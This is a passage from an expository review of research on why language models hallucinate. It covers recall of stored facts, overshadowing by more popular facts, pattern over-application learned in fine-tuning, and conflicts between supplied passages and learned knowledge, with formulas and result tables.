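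Type A errors count against the idea that models hallucinate only when they go beyond their training data. But they don't show that the model learned the fact, because a model can train on a document without storing its contents in a usable form. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish facts a model never stored from facts it stored but could not recall.

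The researchers took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave each model the article text leading up to the fact. If the model could supply the missing detail, they counted the fact as stored. They then asked about the fact without the article, in both directions and with two wordings for each. For example, they might ask where the band Oasis played its first show, and which band played its first show at the Boardwalk club.

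By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without step-by-step reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. The difference depends partly on the scoring, because a fact counted as stored if the model succeeded on either of two tasks, but as recalled only if it answered all four questions correctly. The article text may also have helped the model guess.

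Comparing popular pages with less popular ones is more informative, because the same rules apply to both. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least-viewed fifth. Of the facts it had stored, it recalled 84.6% of those from the most-viewed pages and 63.3% of those from the least-viewed. This suggests that rarity now makes facts harder to recall far more often than it keeps them from being stored, at least for facts in Wikipedia.

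GPT-5 also recalled more stored facts when the question followed the order of the original text (82.9%) than when it reversed that order (74%). But reversed questions were no harder than direct ones when the model could choose from a list of answers, and rewording a question made no significant difference. These results count against an extrapolation account in which the fact was familiar but the reversed question was not. A model can therefore have enough information to recognize an answer that it fails to produce unprompted, and the amount of training text about a fact does not by itself determine which wrong answer the model gives.

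## False answers taken from related, better-known facts

A language model asked to name a famous singer in North Korea answered "Kim Jong Un", the country's leader. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) use this example in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* to introduce overshadowing, in which a model replaces a less common fact with a more common one that shares most of its wording. The training text links North Korea with Kim so often that the country's name outweighed the word "singer".

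A gap in the training data could explain why the model failed to name a real singer, but not why it named Kim. Over-applying a common answer can explain the choice, because Kim is the usual answer to many similar questions. Overshadowing is therefore the strongest case for explaining text hallucinations as interpolation.

### Measuring overshadowing

Zhang and colleagues compare two groups of training statements that share most of their words. The larger group has $m$ statements with the answer $Y_a$, and the smaller has $n$ statements with the answer $Y_b$. Let $X$ be the words that all the statements share, and let $x_a$ and $x_b$ be the words that set the groups apart, such as "leader" and "singer". The popular fact overshadows the rare one when the prompt contains $x_b$ but the model answers $Y_a$. The relative hallucination rate compares how often this happens with how often the model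 gets the popular fact right:

$$R=\frac{p(Y_a\mid X,x_b)}{p(Y_a\mid X,x_a)}$$

If a model gives the popular answer to 90% of the prompts where that answer is right and 45% of those where it is wrong, $R$ is 50%. When $R$ is 100%, the distinguishing word doesn't change how often the model gives the popular answer.

They studied how $R$ depends on three quantities. The first is the popularity ratio, $P=m/n$. The second is the relative length, $L$, which is the length of the whole prompt divided by the length of its distinguishing part. "A famous singer in North Korea is" has seven words, and its distinguishing part is the single word "singer", so $L=7$. The third is $S$, the number of parameters in the model.

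People phrase real facts in too many ways to count exactly, so Zhang and colleagues built artificial statements out of random tokens. They trained models of 160 million to 13 billion parameters on these statements, with popularity ratios from 2:1 to 100:1 and relative lengths from 1:1 to 100:1. The results fitted what they call a log-linear law:

$$R(P)=\alpha\log\frac{P}{P_c},\qquad R(L)=\beta\log\frac{L}{L_c},\qquad R(S)=\gamma\log\frac{S}{S_c}$$

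The other symbols are constants fitted to the data. Each tenfold increase in the popularity ratio adds a fixed number of percentage points to the hallucination rate, and the same holds for relative length and model size. Larger models therefore showed more overshadowing. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models compress their training data more efficiently, and so more readily merge rare facts into common patterns.

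In the paper's example, a ratio of 2:1 meant two statements of the popular fact and one of the rare fact. The dataset sizes for the ordinary-language tasks imply that the rare fact was stated once at every ratio. Errors about the rare fact became more common even though its own coverage stayed the same, so the number of documents about a fact cannot be the only thing that affects errors about it.

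Zhang and colleagues argue that overshadowing can also affect facts that are not rare, but their design has one rare statement per set, so it doesn't test this. Their law depends only on the ratio of the two facts' frequencies, so it predicts no improvement when both facts appear ten times as often. Kandpal and colleagues' document counts suggest that the extra text would help.

### How far the law holds

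Zhang and colleagues used very small training sets. They give the size as 19.6 million tokens in one place and 1.96 million in another, while Dolma, the public training collection for the OLMo models, has three trillion. They also say they trained every model from scratch, but their appendix describes fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on the same artificial data. Their comparison of model sizes mixes several families (Pythia, Phi, GPT-J, Mistral and Llama), which differ in more than size.

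The law also can't hold at every ratio, because a logarithm rises forever and a hallucination rate does not. A simple calculation shows what might happen instead. Suppose that a model answers by a weighted vote among its training statements. A statement counts fully if its distinguishing word matches the prompt, and has a smaller weight $s$ if it shares only the other words. The relative hallucination rate is then

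$$R=\frac{s(P+s)}{sP+1}$$

With $s=0.1$, the formula gives about 18% at a ratio of 2:1, 50% at 10:1 and 91% at 100:1. These points lie close to a straight line when the ratio is plotted on a logarithmic scale. Extending the line through the last two points would give an impossible 130% or so at 1,000:1, whereas the formula gives 99%. The log-linear law may therefore describe the middle of an S-shaped curve.

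Zhang and colleagues tested the law by using the lines fitted to random tokens to predict how often fine-tuned models would hallucinate on ordinary-language tasks. The predictions were off by an average of 8% of the actual rate. However, the tasks were still somewhat artificial. In one, a model learned five invented events with the location "Dubai" and one with the location "Istanbul". The six events had little in common except the wording of the question, so a model that answered "Dubai" for the Istanbul event had merely learned the most common answer.

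The evidence from real training text consists of a few examples. When OLMo was asked for outstanding male nurses, its list included a footballer and a woman. Its training data mentioned female nurses about 22 times as often as male nurses (112,177 mentions to 5,124). When asked who was *not* a theoretical physicist known for the theory of relativity, OLMo named Albert Einstein. This error occurred even though the positive version of the description outnumbered the negative one by only 11,365 to 7,265.

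Zhang and colleagues also lengthened a prompt to GPT-4o, which raises $L$ without retraining. GPT-4o correctly gave a 0% chance of finding the cat alive when told briefly that someone had put a dead cat in Schrödinger's box. When the prompt also described the rest of the famous apparatus, it answered 50%, the usual answer for a cat that starts out alive.

The finding about model size needs the most care. Zhang and colleagues found that the rate of these errors rose with model size in models trained on meaningless tokens. Smith and colleagues found that larger models gave better scholarly references, including on rare topics. Both results could be true if larger models make fewer errors in total but a larger share of those errors comes from popular facts. However, Zhang and colleagues found a rise in the rate of these errors, not just in their share of all errors.

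### Recovering the overshadowed answer

If a popular fact has outweighed a rare one that the model also learned, the right answer should still have some probability. Zhang and colleagues use this in CoDA, a decoding method that changes how a model chooses its next token and needs no further training.

CoDA hides one word of the prompt at a time and checks how the model's predictions change. If hiding "African" in a question about a famous African researcher in machine learning makes little difference, the model was giving that word too little weight. CoDA then scores each plausible next token $y$ by how much the hidden word raises its probability:

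$$\text{score}(y)=\log p(y\mid \text{full prompt})-\log p(y\mid \text{prompt with the word hidden})$$

Suppose the model gives Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian researcher, a probability of 0.50 with the full prompt and 0.60 without "African", and gives an African researcher 0.10 and 0.01 in the same two cases. Bengio scores −0.18 and the African researcher scores 2.30, so CoDA picks the African researcher. To keep out nonsense, CoDA considers only tokens with at least 1% of the top token's probability.

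The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers with ordinary decoding and with CoDA.

| Test | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B with CoDA | Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B with CoDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proverbs with a requested new ending | 28.8 | 41.9 | 31.3 | 42.5 |
| Passages with a name swapped | 8.5 | 26.8 | 12.6 | 27.7 |
| Dates of invented events | 41.4 | 65.0 | 39.5 | 61.2 |
| Random token sequences | 20.8 | 46.8 | 21.6 | 49.5 |

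In the first two tests, the prompt contains the right answer, so they measure whether a model uses what it reads. The last two are better evidence about recall. In those tests, CoDA supplied no new facts, so the models must already have given the right answers some probability. Asking the models to reason step by step did not help with the dates.

The gains in the table are among the largest that Zhang and colleagues report, and on three of the four tests both models still got more than half of the answers wrong. CoDA also helped less as the popularity ratio and relative length increased. The model may assign too little probability to a strongly overshadowed fact for the method to recover it.

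### Links learned from a few examples

Overshadowing requires a popular fact to compete with a rare one, but a model can also make up a fact about someone by applying a pattern it learned from other people. Huang, Zhu and colleagues argue in *Generalization or Hallucination?* (2025) that this process produces both correct inferences and hallucinations. A model that learns Raul lives in Paris can infer that he speaks French. If other Parisians in its training data code in Java, it may also conclude that Raul does. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning because the model draws on facts from its training rather than from the prompt.

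To test the idea, Huang and colleagues invented 100 people and divided them into five groups of 20. Everyone in a group shared two facts, such as a city and a language. They fine-tuned five models on the first fact for all 100 people, but on the second for only four people in each group (20%). They then checked whether the models would extend the second fact to the other 16 in each group.

One version paired cities with their real languages. The other four arbitrarily paired cities with the wrong languages, countries with programming languages, professions with disliked colours, and sports with music. For each person, the models ranked ten candidate answers, made up of the five first facts and the five second facts. The table gives the average rank of the answer that follows the pattern, where 0 means the model ranked it first.

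| Model | City and real language | City and wrong language | Country and code | Profession and colour | Sport and music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

A random ordering of ten candidates gives an average rank of 4.5, so Qwen's 4.55 for cities with the wrong languages shows no transfer. A fairer standard is 2.0, the average for a model that ranks languages above the other candidates but orders them randomly. By that standard, Mistral also learned nothing about the wrong languages, and OLMo and Gemma learned little about colours. Huang and colleagues also tried six learning rates for each combination and reported the one with the best test rank, which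 makes the transfer look stronger than it would at a typical learning rate.

Most of the arbitrary pairings still clearly beat 2.0 after only four examples per group. A second experiment used 500 real people from PopQA and randomly paired ten birthplaces with ten sports. With 20 candidates, a model that knows only that the answer is a sport would average 4.5. The five models averaged between 0.68 and 3.30, although Llama's result varied too much between runs to be very informative.

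Every Parisian whose programming language appeared in the training data used Java, so a statistician with no other information might also guess that Raul uses it. The answer becomes a hallucination when the model states this guess as a fact. The training text never mentioned Raul's programming language, so the model had to guess, and it guessed Java by over-applying the pattern it had learned from other Parisians.

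### Why training favours these links

Huang and colleagues trace the effect to gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights in small steps to reduce its errors. Many settings of the weights can fit the same training data perfectly. In a simplified one-layer transformer, gradient descent tends towards settings that describe the data with a few shared patterns.

A small table shows how this can fill in a missing fact. Ann lives in Paris and codes in Java, and the training data says that Raul lives in Paris but doesn't mention his programming language. Writing 1 for each known link and $x$ for the missing one gives

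$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&x\end{pmatrix}$$

where the rows are Ann and Raul and the columns are Paris and Java. One way to keep weights small is to minimize the sum of their squares, which sets $x=0$ and leaves Raul without a programming language. Another is to minimize the nuclear norm, which adds up the strengths of the separate patterns needed to build the table. For this table with $x\le 1$, the nuclear norm is

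$$\sqrt{x^2-2x+5}$$

The nuclear norm is about 2.24 at $x=0$ and reaches its minimum of 2 at $x=1$, where both rows are identical and a single pattern ("Parisians code in Java") describes everyone. Minimizing the norm therefore links Raul to Java.

Transformers store two of their matrices separately and multiply them together. Huang and colleagues prove that, when a simplified model does this, gradient descent favours a small nuclear norm. When they merged the two matrices into one, the model could represent exactly the same functions and still fitted the training data perfectly, but it no longer extended the second fact to new people. They also prove that the separate version prefers the pattern's answer by a margin of at least

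$$\min\left\{\sqrt{\frac{m_{\text{train}}}{m_{\text{test}}}},\,1\right\}$$

where $m_{\text{train}}$ and $m_{\text{test}}$ are the numbers of people in each group with and without the second fact in training. With four and 16 people, the margin is at least one half of the margin that training requires for known facts. It is above zero even if the training data gives the second fact for just one person, which fits how few examples the real models needed. Nothing in the mathematics depends on whether the link makes sense.

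The proof covers only one layer with fixed attention, so it offers only a possible reason for what large models do. Results from a larger model suggest something similar. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning Gemma 3 12B on several other tasks of this kind often amounted to adding one constant vector to its internal activations, which pushed the model towards a general concept such as caution.

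### Telling similar scientists apart

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* introduces TrapQA to test whether models still make such errors when they know the facts that would prevent them. The dataset includes 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that fits both scientists, then adds a fact that rules one out. The model must choose between the two names.

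The paper illustrates the expected mistake with a question about a university physicist who was important to modern physics but did not come up with special relativity. The correct answer is Enrico Fermi. However, the training text overwhelmingly connects special relativity with Albert Einstein, so a model may respond to "special relativity", miss "did not", and answer Einstein.

In the paper's mathematical model, the prompt activates a shortcut, here from relativity to Einstein, and a correct path to Fermi. If $\pi$ is how often each path occurs in the training data, then under the paper's assumptions

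$$\frac{P(\text{Einstein}\mid\text{prompt})}{P(\text{Fermi}\mid\text{prompt})}\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\pi_{\text{shortcut}}}{\pi_{\text{correct}}}$$

If the shortcut is 100 times as frequent, the model favours Einstein by at least about 100 to 1. But the theorem assumes that the rest of the prompt does not change the odds between the two paths, which means assuming that the model ignores "did not". An extension lets the prompt raise or lower the weight of each path by a factor of up to $B$, and the shortcut is then sure to win only if its advantage exceeds $B^2$. With $B=5$, the model still favours Einstein by at least 4 to 1. With $B=10$, the theorem no longer guarantees that it favours him. The outcome therefore depends on how strongly the model responds to "did not", which the theorem does not establish.

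The Fermi question is only an illustration. In a real test item, the model must choose between Einstein and Edward Witten as the theoretical physicist who held the Gibbs Lectureship, became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society and never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. Two separate questions test for the facts that Einstein won the prize and Witten did not. The table gives the percentage of wrong choices when the model was given only the names and when it was also given both scientists' profiles. The last column gives the share of names-only errors where the model answered both separate questions correctly.

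| Model | Errors with names only | Errors with profiles | Share of errors with both facts known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low reasoning | 2.5 | 0 | 78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high reasoning | 3.2 | 0 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning | 6.2 | 0 | 36 |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 10.3 | 0 | 53 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6 | 0 | 45 |
| GPT-5.2, low reasoning | 11.8 | 0 | 58 |
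| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low reasoning | 23.9 | 0.2 | 61 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2 | 3.4 | 55 |

Guessing would give an error rate of 50%, so 37.2% is a poor result. Gemini's error rates may be artificially low because Gemini helped write the questions. In a similar test, GPT-5.2 had error rates of 7.2% on athletes, 9.6% on musicians and 17.4% on buildings, so the problem is not limited to scientists.

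The last column matters most for explaining hallucination. With low reasoning, Claude answered both separate questions correctly for 2,233 pairs but still chose the wrong scientist in 424 of them. Some of those correct answers could be luck, since each separate question has only two possible answers. But a model that guessed on both would get both wrong as often as both right, and Claude got both wrong for only 25 pairs. It could have known one fact and guessed the other in more than 25 pairs, so luck may account for some of the 424 cases but probably not most.

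The profiles nearly eliminated the errors, which shows that the models can compare two scientists when given the facts. This is weaker evidence for competition between associations than the results from the separate questions, because the profiles would also help a model that had never learned the facts.

In every setting, errors were less common when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two. For Claude with low reasoning, the error rate was 17.4% when the wrong scientist was more famous and 34.2% otherwise. This counts against the simplest version of overshadowing, in which famous names crowd out less famous ones. A likely reason is that models have more information about famous people and can rule them out more easily. For example, almost any model can correctly state that Einstein won a Nobel Prize. The paper concludes that the shortcut must be a link between a person and a particular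 award, institution or role, but it did not measure how often such links appear in training data.

The models got ten of the questions wrong in all eight settings. In one, about an award, every model chose Frances Arnold over Jennifer Doudna. Both are Nobel laureates in chemistry, so the competing facts here concern two well-known people with similar careers, neither of whom lacks coverage.

TrapQA also includes 500 everyday questions in which the prompt states or implies the decisive fact. The paper's introductory example is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, since people usually walk such short distances, but the car has to be there. On the 500 questions, Gemini made 18 mistakes, GPT 44, Claude 81 and DeepSeek without reasoning 182. These mistakes are bad recommendations more than false facts, and some of the intended answers are debatable.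 They do show that models can follow a common association even when they have all the information they need.

### Stable errors and unstable ones

These errors can be hard to detect. In the paper's test on Llama 3.1 8B, the semantic entropy method of Farquhar and colleagues scored only 0.53, barely above chance, at separating right answers from wrong ones on the scientist questions. The method looks for answers that change between attempts, but a strong association can produce the same wrong answer every time.

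Rewording a question is another way to test whether a model has the right answer available. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, call an error a semantic illusion if the model answers correctly under some other wording, instruction or decoding setting that adds no information. The name comes from a well-known question in psychology, "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" People often answer "two", although they know it was Noah's ark. As with the North Korean singer, the familiar parts of the question influence the answer more than the one word that should change it.

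Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations and found that those for reducing them worked far better on semantic illusions than on errors that no rewording fixed. This supports a real difference between errors made when the model has the fact available and errors made when it lacks it. But an error can count as a semantic illusion even if few rewordings fix it. For a typical one, only 17% of the rewordings produced the right answer in one model and 13% in another, so a few lucky guesses could put an error in the wrong group.

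### Is an association a form of interpolation?

A good objection to calling these errors interpolation is that the model reused one complete answer, such as Kim Jong Un or Einstein, in the wrong place rather than blending several answers. The question about the singer also need not lie between any training sentences in the geometric sense. "Association" describes these errors adequately without implying anything about geometry.

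The reply is that the model smooths over shared features. In the weighted vote described earlier, each training statement has more influence on the answer when the prompts are more alike. Statisticians use the same kind of weighted average to interpolate between measurements. As in the earlier example of two people whose names differ only in a middle initial, this averaging blends probabilities, but the user still sees one complete, familiar answer. Too much smoothness also causes mode interpolation in images.

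This reply convincingly describes a possible mechanism, and the one-layer proof gives it some mathematical support. But even on this account, the answers themselves are not blends. The evidence supports the over-application version of interpolation, in which a model carries a fact or pattern over to a case that shares some of its features. It gives little support to the idea that false answers lie between true ones.

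A related theory makes the same point without mentioning interpolation. According to *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Sun and colleagues (2025) trace hallucinations to associations between parts of a text, called subsequences, and the output. A model hallucinates when the misleading associations together outweigh the faithful ones. In the singer example, "famous" and "North Korea" would favour Kim, and only their combination with "singer" would favour someone else.

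A separate question is how many errors over-application explains. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tried to separate errors that depend on what a model associates with the subject of a question from errors that do not. An example of the first kind is saying that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, where he has strong ties, when he was born in Honolulu. An example of the second is giving Portland as the birthplace of an obscure person named Brenda Johnston.

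To tell associated errors from other errors, the researchers blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they counted the error as associated. In Llama 3 8B, this gave 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 others, so about 16% of the errors were associated. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, and a different one would change that share.

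Associated errors were also harder to detect and to reduce through training. Detectors that use the model's internal activations scored 0.86 to 0.93 on unassociated errors but only 0.48 to 0.69 on associated ones, because the activations for associated errors are much like those for correct recall. After the model was trained to decline questions that lead to errors, it declined 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors and 33% of those that had led to associated ones.

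The mix of associated and unassociated errors depended heavily on how well known the subject was. For the least-viewed subjects on Wikipedia, 94% of all answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. For the most-viewed, the figures were 34% and 14%, so associated errors made up nearly a third of the mistakes. Even the Portland answer might come from over-applying a general pattern, such as that people in birthplace answers are often born in large American cities. Blocking attention to the name cannot detect this, because the pattern does not depend on the name Brenda Johnston.

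## When the text in front of the model contradicts what it learned

A model can also answer from a well-learned fact instead of the text a user has just supplied. Researchers call a mismatch between the supplied text and the model's parametric knowledge a knowledge conflict, as in the running example of a passage that contradicts a well-known fact. The passage contains the answer, so a missing fact cannot explain the error. If models revert to memory mostly on famous facts, these errors should be more common for facts that the training data covers well, whereas the errors discussed earlier are more common for rare facts.

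### Swapping a name in a passage

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took a passage saying that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917, changed "Germany" to "Taiwan", and asked whom the United States fought in the First World War. Their model still answered "Germany". They did the same for thousands of questions and summarized the results with a memorization ratio:

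$$M_R=\frac{p_o}{p_o+p_s}$$

$p_o$ is the share of questions on which the model gives the original answer, and $p_s$ is the share on which it gives the substitute. The ratio leaves out answers that match neither, which were common. For example, when an altered passage said that the restaurant name "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", one model answered "the oiled bird".

The models were versions of T5, an early language model, fine-tuned on questions paired with passages. On new questions, the ratio was 27.1% when the answer also appeared in the fine-tuning data and 1.5% when it did not. For answers that appeared in that data, the ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% as the models grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters.

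Both results suggest that stronger memories cause more errors, but a low ratio can also mean that the model never learned the original answer. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out that the ratio doesn't distinguish these cases. Longpre and colleagues kept only questions that the model had answered correctly with the unaltered passage, but the model could have taken those answers from the passage without having learned them before.

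In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023), Xie, Zhang and colleagues suspected that swapping names made the passages incoherent. If "London" replaces "Washington D.C." in a sentence about the capital of the USA, the sentence still mentions the Washington Monument. Models mostly did not follow such passages. Xie and colleagues then had ChatGPT write fluent passages supporting false answers. One described the royal palace in Néma, "the capital of the Kingdom of France".

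The fluent passages were far more persuasive. When models read only two of these passages, the memorization ratio was 3.7% for ChatGPT, 8.9% for GPT-4 and 15.8% for PaLM 2. It rose to 43.0%, 65.4% and 56.8% when they read one passage for each side. In the two-sided test, models gave the remembered answer more often on popular subjects, and GPT-4 gave it for 80% of the most popular questions. But part of the supplied text supported that answer, so giving it was not clearly a hallucination. The result shows that popularity can decide which of two conflicting passages a model follows, but not that it can make a model override text that only contradicts its memory.

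### When following the passage is the mistake

A model that always follows the passage it is given will repeat any falsehood in it. *ClashEval* (2024) measured both this error and the opposite one, in which the model keeps its own wrong answer although the passage is right. It separated questions on which only the model's own answer was right from questions on which only the passage was right. The table gives percentages within each group.

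| Model | Own answer right: followed the passage | Own answer right: kept it | Passage right: kept own wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3 | 58.5 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1 | 43.6 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 49.0 | 38.8 | 7.4 |
| GPT-4o | 60.8 | 32.7 | 4.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6 | 23.7 | 5.7 |

These models, all from 2024 or earlier, kept right answers far more often than wrong ones, probably partly because models tend to be more confident in answers they have learned well. *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites *ClashEval* among the evidence that models tend to rely on memory for facts they predict with high confidence and on the text for less familiar ones.

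How implausible the passage is also matters. When Longpre and colleagues replaced a number or date in the passage with a name, the model gave the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions close to its training data. A human reader might well do the same if a passage gave "the United Nations" as the year of a battle.

Whether the remembered answer counts as an error depends on the task, as with the question about Sherlock Holmes's address. *The Map of Misbelief* (Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez, 2025) gives the example of a text that says Google was founded in 2001. The true date, 1998, would be a hallucination in a summary of that text, but if a user wants to know when Google was founded, "2001" would be the wrong answer.

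### Popularity in newer models

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 open models on 47,299 prompts about the capitals of 218 countries. Each prompt made a false statement, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked for the capital. The researchers estimated how often each country appears in training data from its frequency in a mixed collection of web, encyclopedia and news text. For frequently mentioned countries, 17 of the 31 models were clearly more likely to give the capital they remembered from training instead of the one in the prompt. The models differed widely, and the table shows the percentage of prompts on which each gave the remembered capital.

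| Model | Least-mentioned tenth of countries | Most-mentioned tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 10.9 | 74.5 |
| Qwen3 4B, pretrained only | 2.0 | 65.9 |
| Ministral 3 14B, instruction-tuned | 62.6 | 93.4 |
| Qwen3 14B, pretrained only | 25.3 | 24.0 |
| Qwen3 14B, post-trained | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3 32B, post-trained | 11.4 | 9.3 |

Models of Pythia's size recalled at least 85% of capitals when nothing contradicted them, so not knowing the rarer capitals can explain only part of the rise in Pythia. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that Qwen3's results are flat because a model trained on 36 trillion tokens may store even rare capitals so well that frequency stops mattering. They add that their frequency estimates may not match Qwen's training data.

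The post-trained 14B model may also have used memory too rarely to show any pattern. It almost never gave the remembered capital in a question-and-answer format, but did so 95% of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is". This can't explain the lack of a pattern in the pretrained version, which used memory about a quarter of the time for both rare and common countries.

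Other small changes had large effects. Placing a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of prompts on which Pythia 2.8B followed the statement from 29% to 93%. The same paragraph lowered that share in several Qwen and Ministral models. Only a coherent passage supporting the false claim made all 31 models follow the text more often. Testing with a single prompt format therefore gives a poor estimate of how much a model relies on memory.

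Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested five commercial and open chatbots on 450 PopQA questions, divided into thirds by the subject's Wikipedia page views. Each model read one false sentence, such as a wrong name for a film's director. In one version, it read only the sentence and the question. In another, it had answered the question earlier in the conversation. In a third, which used 100 of the questions, it was told to rely on its own knowledge. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the false sentence, first for the least popular third of subjects and then for the most popular.

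| Model | Sentence alone | After answering first | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 → 98.7 | 95.3 → 71.7 | 11.8 → 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3 → 98.7 | 94.6 → 71.0 | 11.8 → 3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7 → 97.3 | 96.0 → 94.5 | 11.8 → 3.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3 → 94.0 | 64.4 → 43.4 | 76.5 → 39.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7 → 72.0 | 84.6 → 53.8 | 55.9 → 27.3 |

When given only the sentence, four of the five models followed it almost regardless of popularity, so they did not often revert to memory on famous facts. Popularity mattered much more once a model had already answered. For Claude, a tenfold increase in page views then cut the odds of switching to the false answer by about 60%.

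The middle column tests more than memory, because the model's earlier answer was also part of the text it was reading. Models also had fewer correct answers to keep when the subject was rare, since they answered only 40% to 62% of all the questions correctly without a passage, and the analysis did not control for this. Each group in the last column had only 33 or 34 questions, so the decline for Claude, GPT and Gemini is three or four answers.

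The instructions had the largest effect. When told to use only the document, every model followed the false sentence almost every time. Claude could therefore recall many of the right answers and still give false ones, depending on what the user asked for.

Researchers also disagree about whether popularity is the right measure. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that a fact's changeability predicts resistance to a contradicting passage better than its popularity does. Models were harder to persuade about facts that change over time or that people dispute. This fits poorly with a simple account in which one strong learned answer overrides the passage, because such facts should have several competing answers in the training data.

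Jeripity Venkata found the opposite on PopQA. A subject's popularity predicted the model's resistance to contradicting text, and the number of edits to the subject's Wikidata entry did not improve the prediction. The questions probably explain part of the disagreement, because PopQA asks mostly about stable facts, such as who directed a film, and edits to an entry seldom mean that the fact being asked about has changed.

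### Recall and copying inside the model

A language model moves information from earlier tokens to later ones through attention heads, small units that each determine which earlier positions to draw on. Feed-forward layers sit between the attention layers and process each position separately. Jeripity Venkata summarizes earlier work that found that some heads mainly pass on recalled facts, while others mainly copy from the supplied text. That work traced unfaithful answers to copying heads losing what they have picked up from the text and feed-forward layers adding too much recalled knowledge.

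Fouilhé and colleagues describe later experiments in which heads switched between the two roles when the conflict changed slightly, so turning one head up or down did not reliably steer the model. In their own tests, they converted the model's internal state after each layer into word probabilities. The probabilities of the remembered and supplied answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network.

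Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*, measured how much a passage contributes at the moment a model chooses a fact. Attention adds up information from all earlier positions, so they could isolate the part that comes from the passage:

$$B_{\ell,i}=\sum_{a}\;\sum_{s\,\in\,\text{passage}}\alpha^{(a)}_{i\leftarrow s}\,V^{(a)}_{\ell}(s)\,W^{(a)}_{O}$$

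For head $a$ in layer $\ell$, $\alpha$ is the attention from position $i$ to position $s$, $V$ is the information stored at $s$, and $W_O$ converts it into a form that later layers use. Removing $B$ blocks this direct route from the passage but leaves the rest of the prompt in place.

They did this in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. When the models had originally stated a fact from the passage correctly, they still did so in only 10% to 17% of cases without the passage's contribution. Chen and colleagues also took real hallucinations from RAGTruth, a collection of human-labeled model outputs, and restarted the models just before each false detail. The models gave the supported fact in about 62% of these restarts with the passage's contribution and in 8% to 14% without it.

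They then looked at cases where a model still chose the wrong token. The margin compares the supported token $y^*$ with its strongest competitor:

$$m=\log p(y^*)-\max_{v\ne y^*}\log p(v)$$

For the real hallucinations, the margin was typically about −5.4, so the wrong token was around 220 times as likely as the one the passage supported. Strengthening the passage's contribution with a weight of four made the supported token the more likely one in 32.5% of cases, while a random change of the same size did so in 5.0%. The strengthening also raised the share of continuations that stated the supported fact from 28.8% to 57.5%.

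In these models, a passage can leave a clear trace in the internal state and still have too little influence on the decisive token. This is more consistent with a competing influence than with a failure to take in an unfamiliar text. But Chen and colleagues did not vary the popularity of the facts, and a false detail in a summary may not be something the model remembered. Their results show that something outweighed the passage, but they don't identify what it was.

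Hajji and colleagues found a related pattern when they tested ways to detect hallucinations in six open models. Methods that compare repeated answers, such as semantic entropy, generally failed to detect errors that contradict the supplied text. Measuring the models' attention to that text worked better. Strong memories may be the reason, as with the questions about similar scientists, but the tests also included questions that the passage did not answer.

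### Strong memory or unfamiliar input?

The interpolation account explains these errors as over-application. Warsaw appears as the capital of Poland so often in training text that the model gives that answer even for a passage in which it is false. Learned answers are strong where training data are dense, so these errors should be most common for famous facts.

Defenders of extrapolation can reply that the input is unfamiliar. Poland and London are both common in training text, but passages that give London as the capital of Poland are rare. The better established a fact is, the smaller the share of passages that contradict it. Both explanations therefore predict more errors on famous facts, so the rise in Pythia's errors with frequency does not favor either one.

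An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by stating each fact equally often in training and varying only how many documents contradict it. If unfamiliarity causes the errors, models trained without such documents should revert to memory most often, and adding the documents should reduce the errors. If the strength of the memory causes them, the errors should depend mainly on how often training states the fact.

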